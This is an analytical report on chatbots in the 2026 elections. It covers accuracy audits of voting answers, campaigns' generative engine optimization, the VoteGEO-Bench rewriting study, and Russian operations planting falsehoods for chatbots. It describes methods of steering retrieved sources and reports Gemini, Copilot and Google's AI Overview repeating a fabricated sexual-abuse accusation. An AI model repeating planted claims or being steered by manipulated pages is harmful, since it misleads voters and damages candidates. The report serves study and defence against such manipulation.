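The 0% is less reassuring than it looks, partly because Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 responses were just links, with no claims that could be wrong. States United also counted missing information separately. ChatGPT left out known candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor and mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all its responses.

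The questions also differed in difficulty. States United asked basic questions, such as when the general election was. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or controversies, and included questions about unusual situations, so their 12% probably overstates the problem for an average voter with a simple question. They classed another 16% of answers as incomplete.

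Demos, a British think tank, found the worst errors. According to The New York Times, several chatbots invented candidates and made up financial scandals or accusations of nepotism. Some wrongly said that an incumbent was running. Such falsehoods could directly affect whom a voter chooses, unlike a wrong registration deadline, which affects whether someone can vote.

Gardner's 13.9% includes errors of little practical importance. Of the answers on voting logistics, 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all question types, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

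Chatbots' election answers have probably become more accurate since the previous election. Fast Company describes a 2024 test in which the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson found that half of the answers from five models were inaccurate. No 2026 audit of chatbots' answers about American voting rules found an error rate close to that, though none of these audits asked the same questions as the 2024 test.

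### Whether the testers used the same chatbot as voters

Gardner reports that one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to McQue's report for NPR, Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, which connects other companies' software directly to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

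Providers have made this objection before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* quotes a response to a 2024 test saying that Meta's Llama 2 was for developers and not what the public would use. The objection is reasonable because a provider's website can add its own system prompt, filters and links to official information. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for five of their six models. For the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark, they typed every question into the public chatbot by hand.

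The nonprofit's reply would largely answer Anthropic's objection if the web results really were close, but "comparable" is too vague to show that they were. To compare the two versions properly, researchers would need to ask both the same questions on the same days. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the developer interface and 25% on the website, they would need about 500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

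Other audits partly support Claude's low ranking. Claude was one of the two worst chatbots at naming congressional districts in the Post's tests. In the June audit, 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 89% of GPT-5.5's. That gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini, which scored 84%, could be due to chance, because each model answered only 150 English questions about voting rules.

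### Answers in Spanish

Every model in the June audit gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. Across all models, 55% of Spanish answers about voting rules were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers. Most of the difference came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option to cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The largest gap the researchers describe was on whether people could vote by mail in a particular state. On that question, 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points less than in English.

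Chatbots also failed to answer more often in Spanish. In Gardner's figures, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Part of the remedy is therefore for election offices to publish more pages in Spanish.

### Questions that contain a false claim

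De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting machines or noncitizens voting. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and took no clear position in most of the rest.

The chatbots did best on specific allegations of past fraud, which journalists and fact-checkers had already covered extensively. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The researchers warn that the high overall rate may not apply to new or very local rumours, which few people have had time to check. They also asked each question only once, whereas a user who believes the claim may keep arguing.

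## Testing whether a campaign can change a chatbot's answer

Campaigns can try to change a chatbot's answers by changing the web pages it reads, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). In the 2026 midterms, firms and advocacy groups sold GEO to candidates for $9 to $50,000 a month. New material about a little-known candidate can get into a chatbot's answers. It is much less clear whether a campaign can improve what a chatbot says about a well-known candidate, or whether doing so would win votes.

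### The idea behind GEO

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*, a study of how the owner of a web page could get more of it into a chatbot's answer. They tested several ways of rewriting pages on a varied set of questions. Adding citations, quotations and statistics helped most, and the best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. That increase is relative, so a page that supplied 20% of an answer would rise to 28% at most.

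The first methods applied one fixed rule to every page. Later ones work out what the user is likely to want, or fit a page to several related questions at once, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, using software that learns what kinds of page a particular chatbot tends to use and rewrites pages to match. The software did better than earlier methods, even with pages that started with little visibility, and did not make the chatbot's answers less useful.

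Sellers of GEO promise more than this research supports, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. A page's visibility depends on the chatbot, the date, the user's location and wording, whether the chatbot searches at all, and chance. The survey also discusses a 2025 study by Puerto and colleagues with contrary results. That study doesn't refute the original study, because it measured a different outcome, but it did cover cases in which several parties optimize their pages. This is normal in an election, since opposing campaigns can each hire a consultant.

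Honest improvements and manipulation both work by changing the text that the chatbot reads. The survey proposes telling them apart by whether the new text is true, keeps the original meaning, discloses its origin and contains no hidden instructions to the model. By that standard, a candidate who answers common questions on a campaign website is doing ordinary campaigning.

### What candidates tried in 2026

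Dustin Lloyd, an Army veteran running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, is the best-known example. Chatbots had only basic information about him and left out his focus on helping small businesses. One at first recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses, The New York Times reported in July. After Lloyd published a page of questions and answers about himself, chatbots connected his personal history to his policy goals, and the one that had recommended Lakins favoured him instead.

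Lloyd was following a report from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June. CampSight puts voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots in ordinary browser sessions and collects the answers. According to Stocktonia, a California news site, it can also ask questions as different kinds of voters, such as a single mother concerned about child care or a retiree who depends on Social Security. It then suggests changes, and Lloyd's report recommended clearer wording on his policy pages, better entries on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, code that makes his site easier for search engines to read, and threads on Reddit.

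When one candidate ran for the board of the Denver area's transit district, chatbots gave uncertain answers about what the board did or said it wasn't a real office. He got Ballotpedia to add profiles of himself and his opponents so that it would list the race, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Amanda Litman, a cofounder of Run for Something, said that for a time chatbots left out the Democrat when asked who was running for the US Senate in Mississippi. She blamed a lack of well-organised information rather than censorship.

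Run for Something also studied Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. Most chatbots ranked him sixth on affordability for working-class people, the cost of living and education funding, and they often cited Reddit threads. The group's case study treats these answers as one reason for his defeat. But voters and chatbots had access to the same news stories and Reddit threads, so the same material may have lowered both his vote and his chatbot rankings. He also placed higher in the primary than in most of the chatbots' rankings on these issues.

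People who work on this disagree about how much control candidates have. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, told Marketplace that they have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that language models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process well. The cases above suggest that Haines is right about missing facts, which a candidate can often supply with one good page. They provide little evidence that candidates can control how favorably a chatbot describes someone thousands of people have already written about.

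### The pitch to Mike Minogue

The most ambitious plan to become public came from Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, in a presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. It offered hundreds of policy pages, paid placements, and YouTube and Reddit content. Visigent would track how chatbots answered political questions and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The presentation claimed that Reddit is "disproportionately weighted in retrieval", according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

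That claim comes from a company selling Reddit content. Litman's team did find that chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook and Instagram. But in Gardner's audit of close races, chatbots cited local and regional news almost three times as often as all social media combined. Haines told Reuters that in the summer of 2025 his team saw a remark on Reddit appear in chatbots' answers the next day. He added that the danger had not really materialised in 2026, because the models had become good at recognising credible information.

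There is no evidence that the Minogue campaign bought the plan. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters described a proposal and did not report that anyone had carried it out. The campaign did not respond to Reuters. Visigent said it had six campaigns as clients but wouldn't name them, so outsiders can't check its results. The presentation is good evidence of what consultants were offering in 2026, but it doesn't show that the methods work.

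The prices below come from 尧 (2026), in *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters story.

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| CampSight: monitoring and advice | $9–250 a month (custom prices for state and federal races) |
| Visigent: software only | $134 a month |
| Visigent: large clients that need editorial and development work | up to $9,000 a month |
| Visigent: political consulting | from $5,000 a month |
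| Visigent: political consulting with paid media, placements or influencers | up to $50,000 a month |
| Visigent: success fee for a "category win" | up to $200,000 |

Consultants tie their fees to "AI recommendation share", meaning how often chatbots mention the candidate in their answers. This counts any mention, not just recommendations, so an answer about a scandal would count too. The result also depends on which questions the consultant asks. A campaign that pays for success should agree on the questions beforehand and have someone else count the mentions.

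### Comparing candidates with one another

Several studies have looked for a link between a candidate's website and chatbots' answers. Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, commissioned one from the marketing company Evertune. It found that in Georgia's Senate race, chatbots cited the campaign pages of the Democrat Jon Ossoff more than those of the Republican Mike Collins. The researchers credited Ossoff's detailed and clearly labelled issue pages, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. But Ossoff was also the sitting senator, while Collins was a member of the House, and they differed in many other ways that could affect citations.

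In the same study, chatbots described the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. Evertune's explanation is that models reproduce a message best when campaign pages, official records and news coverage all present it the same way. If so, a single candidate can have only a limited effect on chatbots' answers by editing one website.

Evidence that chatbots cite a campaign's website doesn't show that they describe the candidate more favourably. The Center for Campaign Innovation examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for the House and Senate. Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers and made up 15% of all citations, half the share of the regional press. Answers that cited the candidate's own site were no more favourable than the others. They could still contain the campaign's preferred wording, and because the citations weren't randomly assigned,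 other differences between the answers could hide a small effect.

In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Gehrke estimated that if the share of citations a campaign controls rose by ten percentage points, its material would appear about 72,000 more times in AI summaries shown to voters. The estimate counts only appearances on a screen, and many people don't read the sources or even the whole summary.

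### Why a before-and-after comparison proves little

Chatbots often change their answers even when nobody has edited anything. When the Center for Campaign Innovation asked a chatbot the same question about a candidate twice, the two answers had the same favourability rating only 66% of the time. The new page in Lloyd's story therefore may not have caused the change in the chatbot's recommendation.

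Suppose a campaign puts five questions to three chatbots, does nothing to influence them, and asks again. About 34% of the 15 ratings will differ. If those changes are equally likely to be up or down, 17% of the ratings will improve, which is two or three of the 15. If the ratings also vary independently, the chance that at least one improves is about 94%, so a consultant who wants to report a success will almost always be able to, even though the campaign did nothing.

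A chatbot's recommendation can also change by chance. If it picks Lloyd half the time and Lakins half the time, one pair of answers in four will favour Lakins first and Lloyd second. Candidates are also most likely to seek help after a bad answer. If that answer was unusually bad by chance, the next one will probably be better whatever they do. Dozens of campaigns have used CampSight, but a newspaper is more likely to write about one for which the chatbot's answer changed.

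Other things also change between the two answers. The provider may update its model, a newspaper may publish a profile, or the opponent may edit a website too. For example, ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief dropped within weeks, and no campaign caused the drop.

The stronger evidence in Lloyd's story is that, after he published the page, the answers contained the personal history he had put there. Chance variation can make a chatbot choose a different candidate, but it is unlikely to produce new and correct facts about someone's life. The answers therefore probably drew on the page, or on another that repeated it. It is much less certain that the page also caused the new recommendation.

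In a more convincing live test, the tester would ask the chatbot the same question many times. They would need about 100 answers before the edit and 100 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in how often it recommends a candidate. They would also track similar candidates who change nothing. If the chatbot's recommendation rate for those candidates rises from 40% to 52% over the same period, only 8 of the 20 points are due to the edit. Run for Something had more than 300 candidates and organisations on CampSight's waiting list. It could have run this test at little extra cost by choosing at random who got help first.

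### The controlled test

Researchers can remove most of these problems by keeping the pages fixed. They save the set of pages that a search returned for a question, called the pool, and have a language model answer the question from the pool with web search turned off. Then they replace one page, d, with a rewritten version, leave the other pages as they were, and have the model answer again. The effect on a target t, which may be a candidate or a party, is

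Δ = φ(t, new answer) − φ(t, old answer)

where φ measures how much of an answer concerns t. No newspaper or opponent can interfere, because the model sees nothing outside the pool. Chance remains, so researchers repeat the procedure and also run a placebo, in which they generate a second answer without changing any page.

The most informative choice for φ is share of voice, the fraction of an answer's party-related words that concern the target. The researchers divide each sentence's words equally among the parties it mentions and ignore sentences that mention none.

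| | Words in sentences only on party A | Words in sentences on both | Words in sentences only on party B | Party A's share of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 40 | 20 | 40 | (40 + 10) ÷ 100 = 50% |
| New answer | 43 | 20 | 37 | (43 + 10) ÷ 100 = 53% |

So Δ is 3 percentage points, or three words in a hundred. Two simpler measures give different results for the same pair of answers. Mention coverage, the share of answers that mention the party at all, doesn't change, because both answers mention party A. Win rate, the share of answers in which the party gets the most words (with a tie between two parties counting as half), jumps from 50% to 100%. Over many answers the jumps average out, but a consultant who reported only the win rate for a few questions could make a tiny edit seem to have a large effect.

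### VoteGEO-Bench: two elections and 11 kinds of rewriting

Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, applied this test to the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election for Japan's House of Representatives.

For the United States, they used 260 questions that someone had entered into Google almost daily for the 106 days before the vote, along with the results. They recovered versions of the pages from as close as possible to the original date, mostly through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pools averaged about nine pages. For Japan, they used 25 requests for voting advice that other researchers had put to chatbots with web search during one week in February 2026. Those pools were larger, averaging 63 pages, because each combined the citations from answers to many kinds of user. The full collection has 17,251 pages.

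The rewriting tests used 109 of the American questions, those that most directly evaluate or compare candidates, and all 25 Japanese ones. Three models wrote the answers: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini also rewrote the pages, using 11 methods in four categories:

- **Structure (two methods):** reorganises a page, with clearer sections or a layout made for language models, without changing the facts.
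- **Evidence (three methods):** adds quotations, statistics or references to authorities.
- **Style (four methods):** changes the wording, for example to make it simpler or more technical.
- **Argumentation (two methods):** stresses how one side differs from its rivals, or raises objections and answers them.

The researchers tested each method with and without telling the rewriting model which party to help. They repeated everything three times.

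### Naming the party to help

Rewriting almost never helped the target when no party was named. The researchers compared 36 averages, one for each combination of category, model and measure. Only one showed a significant gain, and four showed significant losses. When a party was named, 24 of the 36 showed significant gains.

A product page is normally about one product, so a better page helps that product. But 92% of the American political pages mentioned both major parties, so making such a page clearer can help either party. Among the Japanese pages the researchers checked that the model had rewritten to stress contrasts without a named party, about a quarter strengthened an opponent, and a quarter no longer named the target.

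The data include the same question on several days, which can make results look more certain than they are. After correcting for this and for the large number of comparisons, the researchers still found significant gains in 18 of the 36 averages with a named party, and in none of the averages without a named party.

### Gains of a few percentage points

The next table gives the average gains, in percentage points, with a named party. The target in the United States was the Democratic Party, but tests with the Republican Party had the same overall pattern. The researchers divided Japan's 11 parties into three groups by vote share.

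| | US: share of voice | US: win rate | Japan, largest parties: mention coverage | Japan, smallest parties: mention coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 54.4% | 58.9% | 72.4% | 28.6% |
| Structure | +1.5 | +1.9 | +4.3 | +4.1 |
| Argumentation | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Evidence | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Style | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |

Changes to structure and argumentation worked best in both countries. The two best single methods were reorganising the page and stressing how a party differs from its rivals. Each ranked in the top three in at least 13 of 18 combinations of model, election and measure.

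Adding evidence to a page worked less well than the original research on generative engine optimization (GEO) would suggest. But Aggarwal and colleagues measured how visible the rewritten page was, while Zhang and Xiao measured how many words of the answer were about a party. An added statistic may get a page cited without making the chatbot write more about the candidate.

The result for structure is encouraging for honest campaigns, because the restructuring prompts told the model to keep the facts unchanged. The evidence methods may add material that wasn't on the original page, and nobody systematically checked whether it was true. A campaign that asks a language model to add persuasive numbers to a policy page could easily publish invented ones, and it would gain less than it would from better headings.

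Small parties gained about as many percentage points as large ones, so their relative gains were much larger. With structural rewriting, Japan's smallest parties went from 28.6% to 32.7% of answers, a relative rise of 14%, compared with 6% for the largest parties. Their win rate, the share of answers in which they got the most words, rose by half, but only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between models. Stressing contrasts raised the win rate of Japan's largest parties by 9.8 points with GPT-4o mini and 1.8 with Gemini, but changed it by −0.6 with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was also more likely to refuse questions that asked for a judgment of the candidates, which left fewer answers to influence. A provider's policy on political questions may therefore limit GEO more than any filter on web pages, though three models are too few to establish this.

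Some gains are also no larger than the changes that occur by chance. In the placebo runs, averages for individual models moved by up to 1.4 points even though every page stayed the same. The gain from reorganising a page looks especially unstable with Gemini. The Democrats' share of voice rose by 3.2 points in the main test, but by only 0.3 points when the researchers also ran the method as the baseline for a later experiment, apparently on the same questions. The gain from stressing contrasts was similar both times (1.2 and 1.5 points), so that result deserves more trust.

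In shopping, by contrast, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) moved products from the bottom of a list to the top in most of their trials (*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*). Consultants who quote such results to a campaign are describing a much easier task than the one the campaign faces.

### What users say about themselves

Zhang and Xiao also added a description of the voter to each American question. They tried 15 descriptions, including racial groups, genders, party supporters and profiles based on the questionnaires from Lin and colleagues' persuasion experiment.

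Rewriting raised the Democrats' share of voice for nearly every kind of voter, and the size of the gain did not vary consistently between kinds. The party a user claimed had a large effect on the share. With GPT-4o mini, the Democrats' share was 61.1% for a user who claimed to be a Democrat and 49.5% for one who claimed to be a Republican, a gap of 11.6 points. Stressing contrasts on one page added only 2.2 points for the Democrat. The gap was much smaller with GPT-5 mini (3.4 points) and Gemini (3.0), but still larger than the gain from rewriting. Race and gender shifted the share by at most 2.5 points.

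The questionnaire profiles described traits such as religiosity and interest in politics, but didn't name a party. These hints hardly changed GPT-4o mini's answers, but seemed to affect the other two models' answers somewhat more.

A voter who mentions a party, as Mia Taylor did by asking for progressive groups, can thus change the answer more than a campaign can by rewriting one page. An auditor who tests a chatbot without describing the user misses this important source of variation. A campaign's consultant may also see a different answer from the ones its supporters and opponents get.

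### Sources that a campaign can change

Rewriting a web page can affect a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot reads that page. Zhang and Xiao therefore sorted the cited websites by how easily a party can publish on them or change them. The first column covers four chatbots in the Japanese election, and the second covers Google's ordinary search results in the American one.

| Kind of source | Chatbots, Japan | Google results, US |
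|---|---|---|
| News media | 46–61% | about 51% |
| Parties' and candidates' own sites and other self-published pages | 25–44% | 5.1% |
| Open platforms such as Reddit | up to 22% | 4.5% |
| Government and other independent institutions | 1.4–3.0% | 39.3% |

The Japanese chatbots relied heavily on material that parties control. But the table can't show that chatbots rely on it more than search engines do, because the countries and questions differ. All the Japanese questions asked which party to vote for, and a party's site is a natural source for its position. In the American studies by Gardner and the Center for Campaign Innovation, campaign websites made up at most 15% of chatbots' citations.

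The pages that chatbots cite also change from day to day. In Japan, between 3% and 9% of the pages cited on an issue appeared on every day of the test week. The share was higher for long-standing issues such as social insurance and nuclear power, and lowest for constitutional amendment, which was more in the news. The websites cited changed less than the individual pages, with 14% to 22% appearing every day.

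In the American Google results, 12.5% of pages about the candidates' backgrounds appeared on all seven sampled days, which were spread over three and a half months. For questions comparing the candidates, only 0.8% of pages did. This measure is strict, since it excludes any page missing on even one day. Still, it suggests that a biography can stay useful to a campaign for months, while a campaign that wants to influence comparisons would have to keep publishing.

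### From the laboratory to a live chatbot

Zhang and Xiao kept web search off partly for ethical reasons. A live test would have meant publishing rewritten political pages that real voters might find, and copies could remain in archives after the researchers took them down. The test therefore skips the first step, getting a page into the pool of sources.

If a search returns the campaign's page for only 30% of the questions, a gain of 3 points shrinks to an average of 0.9. The gain could also be larger than the test shows, because better pages may rank higher in search. Haines told WTOP that work on AI answers includes everything needed for traditional search and more. A test that only rewrites pages already in the pool also can't measure the effect of adding information that chatbots lacked, as the Denver candidate's Ballotpedia entry did.

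The test also changed one page at a time, whereas the Minogue pitch proposed hundreds. Nobody has tested whether the effects of many pages add up. They may not, because a chatbot's answer has limited space and the chatbot may treat near-identical pages as one. Opponents can also publish their own pages.

All three models were small, and their providers have since released much stronger ones. The difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini suggests that newer models may be harder to influence, but it is only one comparison. A more basic problem is that the exposure measures count all words about a party, favourable or not, so a page that led a chatbot to write more about a candidate's tax fraud would count as a success.

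### From answers to votes

VoteGEO-Bench had no human participants, so it did not measure opinions or votes. Zhang and Xiao leave human persuasion to future work. They justify studying exposure with psychological research showing that people find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly, even when it is false. This research is a reason to expect some effect, but a slightly longer passage in one answer is a very weak form of repetition.

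No published study appears to have traced the effect of an edited page through a chatbot's answer to a voter's choice. The closest is a side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, but the researchers had also told the chatbot to argue for a side, which an outside campaign can't do. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by randomly showing people either the old or the new answer about two unfamiliar candidates, then asking whom they would vote for. Using fictional candidates would avoid the risk of influencing a real election.

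Until someone does this, only a rough calculation is possible. Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot whom to vote for, in line with AP-NORC's September poll, and guess that 30% of them follow its recommendation. In a governor's race with 2 million voters, 200,000 would ask. If better pages changed the recommendation in 2% of the answers, 4,000 people would get a different recommendation and 1,200 would follow it. The margin would change by 2,400 votes, or 0.12 percentage points.

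Suppose 500 of the 5,000 voters in a state legislative primary ask a chatbot whom to vote for. A candidate with almost no online presence publishes a new page, and it changes the recommendation in every answer. If 150 of those voters switch to that candidate, the margin changes by 300 votes, or 6 percentage points. This assumes the largest possible effect on the answers, and many chatbots decline to recommend anyone. Evertune found that chatbots would not endorse a candidate, though Haines calls them "surprisingly willing" to say whom to vote for. But even a quarter of that effect could decide a close primary, and the page might take only an afternoon to make.

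## Recognising falsehoods planted for chatbots to repeat

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a lie planted there. Influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake identities, fabricated content or hidden sponsorship, have spread such lies for years. Recent tests suggest that the main chatbots now reject most of the well-known ones. They have much more trouble with accusations that are only a few hours old, such as one that appeared in the 2026 Senate race in Texas.

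### The fake accusation against James Talarico

Suppose a candidate for office once taught at a middle school. The day after early voting opens, an X account posts two videos in which a man falsely says that he is a former pupil and that the candidate sexually assaulted him.

Zyon Lewis is a real person, and Talarico did teach him. But Lewis did not make the videos, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He told the fact-checkers by phone that the videos were "very bad AI", that nothing like that had happened, and that someone had probably used pictures from his Facebook account.

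The ID number of each post on X encodes when it was posted, and archived web pages carry time stamps, so one can date much of the story to the minute.

| Texas time | Hours since the post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 10:10 a.m. | 0 | The account posts the accusation |
| October 21, morning | Almost 24 | Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeat it |
| October 21, 1:01 p.m. | 27 | A Google News search finds no report by an established outlet |
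| October 21, by 1:46 p.m. | Under 28 | NewsGuard's rebuttal is online |
| October 21, after 1:58 p.m. | 28 or more | Lead Stories publishes its interview with the real Lewis |
| October 27 | About a week | Copies are still online, some with hundreds of shares |

Someone had set up the account in September. About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, then larger political accounts shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers, according to Sellers (2026) in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*. The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea, cited in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). This count is sometimes reported as 850,000 people, but one person can account for several views. X later removed the original posts and suspended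 the users.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a test of chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. When asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse, Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, though the pages it cited did not mention the matter. A good answer would have been that an X account had made the accusation and nobody had confirmed it.

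Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and used to run the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argues that chatbots made the claim seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and brought it to a much broader audience than a post could reach. Her point about authority is convincing, but there is no evidence for the broader audience because nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about the claim. Most people who ask whether a candidate has been accused of abuse have probably already heard that they have, and for them the chatbot wrongly confirms a rumour. AI Overview is more worrying because it can appear to people who only meant to run a search.

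### Who made the video

The research firm Graphika concluded on October 21, with high confidence, that the videos came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for using fake whistleblowers. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence. In 2024 the same operation spread a nearly identical accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and also a former teacher.

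MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, also found that accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 content. This is stronger evidence than resemblance alone, because anyone can copy a method. Linvill links the network to a second video, a fake newscast that used a former intern's name and picture to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio.

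After a classified briefing on October 21, Senator Mark Warner said that Russia was "going after Democrats" and named Talarico as a target. But on the eve of the election, Shalev (2026) could find no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency. Shalev was writing in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, a newsletter critical of the administration. The Russian embassy didn't respond to the Associated Press, and Russia has previously denied interfering.

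The attribution is therefore strong, though it rests on patterns of behaviour, and no public evidence shows who made the files. Voters didn't need the attribution to know that the video was fake, since one phone call to Lewis was enough to establish that.

### Data voids

A data void is a question on which little reliable material exists online, so answers to it draw on whatever is published first. Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. A newly invented accusation almost inevitably creates a void, because reputable news organisations check a story before publishing it, and by then the inventors' version is already online.

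In the first few hours, a search for the accusation might return ten passages that are all copies of the original post or comments on it. A model answering from them would appear to have ten sources but would really have one. Its training doesn't help, because the training text ends months before the accusation was made. Checking the details may even make the accusation seem more credible, since a chatbot would have found that Talarico did teach at that school that year and that Lewis was in his class.

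The gap in search results begins to fill when someone publishes a rebuttal. Once two fact-checks and a news story are online, a search for the accusation will probably return at least one of them. Fact-checks are easy to match to the question because they usually state the false claim in the headline. This fits the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, in which chatbots did best on false claims that journalists had already covered extensively.

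Nobody seems to have published hourly tests of what chatbots said about Talarico, so how quickly the risk fell is unknown. It probably didn't fall to zero. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation from them both before and after it published articles on the subject.

The first thing to check in a chatbot's answer during a campaign is how old the claim is. If it is less than a day or two old, the number of links under the answer is very weak evidence for it. It is better to open the links, see whether they mention the claim at all, and trace each one back to a person or document. If they all lead to one recent account, the claim has only one source, however many sites repeat it.

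AI detectors are of limited use because they assess only how a video was made, not whether its claims are true. They would not flag a false accusation read out by a hired actor. Lead Stories ran the Talarico videos through a detector, which rated them more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

### Does the Pravda network feed chatbots on purpose?

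Storm-1516 may not have targeted chatbots at all, and Brandt thinks chatbots may have helped the operation only incidentally. The argument over whether Russian operations target chatbots deliberately is mostly about another project, the Pravda network. It consists of nearly 300 websites, according to Decode39, that pose as legitimate news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages.

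In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. Its testers asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. They presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 linked directly to Pravda articles.

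One reason to suspect that the Pravda network deliberately targets chatbots is that it published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet its sites have very few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for AI companies, and called this "LLM grooming". In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who has worked on other Russian fake news sites, told an audience there that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. But Dougan doesn't run the Pravda network, and a site with few readers may have other purposes, such as ranking in ordinary search results or impressing whoever pays for it.

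Alyukov and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. These references tended to appear where better sources were scarce. They concluded that such gaps, known as data voids, were the main cause rather than successful grooming, and that publishing more reliable material would do more good than filtering.

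Both explanations can apply to the same false answer, because someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim would do best to choose a data void, a subject that nobody else has written about. Neither study could observe intent. NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes repeated the network's claims, and Alyukov and colleagues found that this was uncommon with the questions they asked. Alyukov and colleagues have the better argument on the practical issue, because flooding the web with articles doesn't seem to have changed what chatbots say on subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

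One of NewsGuard's 2026 test questions shows how narrow such a subject can be. According to Decode39, it concerned a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while trying to cross a river into Hungary. A Russian operation invented the report, and 11 Pravda sites amplified it. Few outlets write about invented reports, but the claim could be checked against Ukrainian officials' figure of 70 deaths along the country's whole border.

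### Why tests give such different rates

Most of the gap between a third and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats certain false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% of its answers to leading questions, and 60% of its answers to requests for articles promoting the claims. Its rate of repeating them would be 33% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 10% on a test with only neutral questions.

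The first number can help show how useful the chatbot would be to a propagandist, and the second what an ordinary voter is likely to see. The results also depend on which claims the tester picks, since obscure falsehoods will produce more failures than famous ones.

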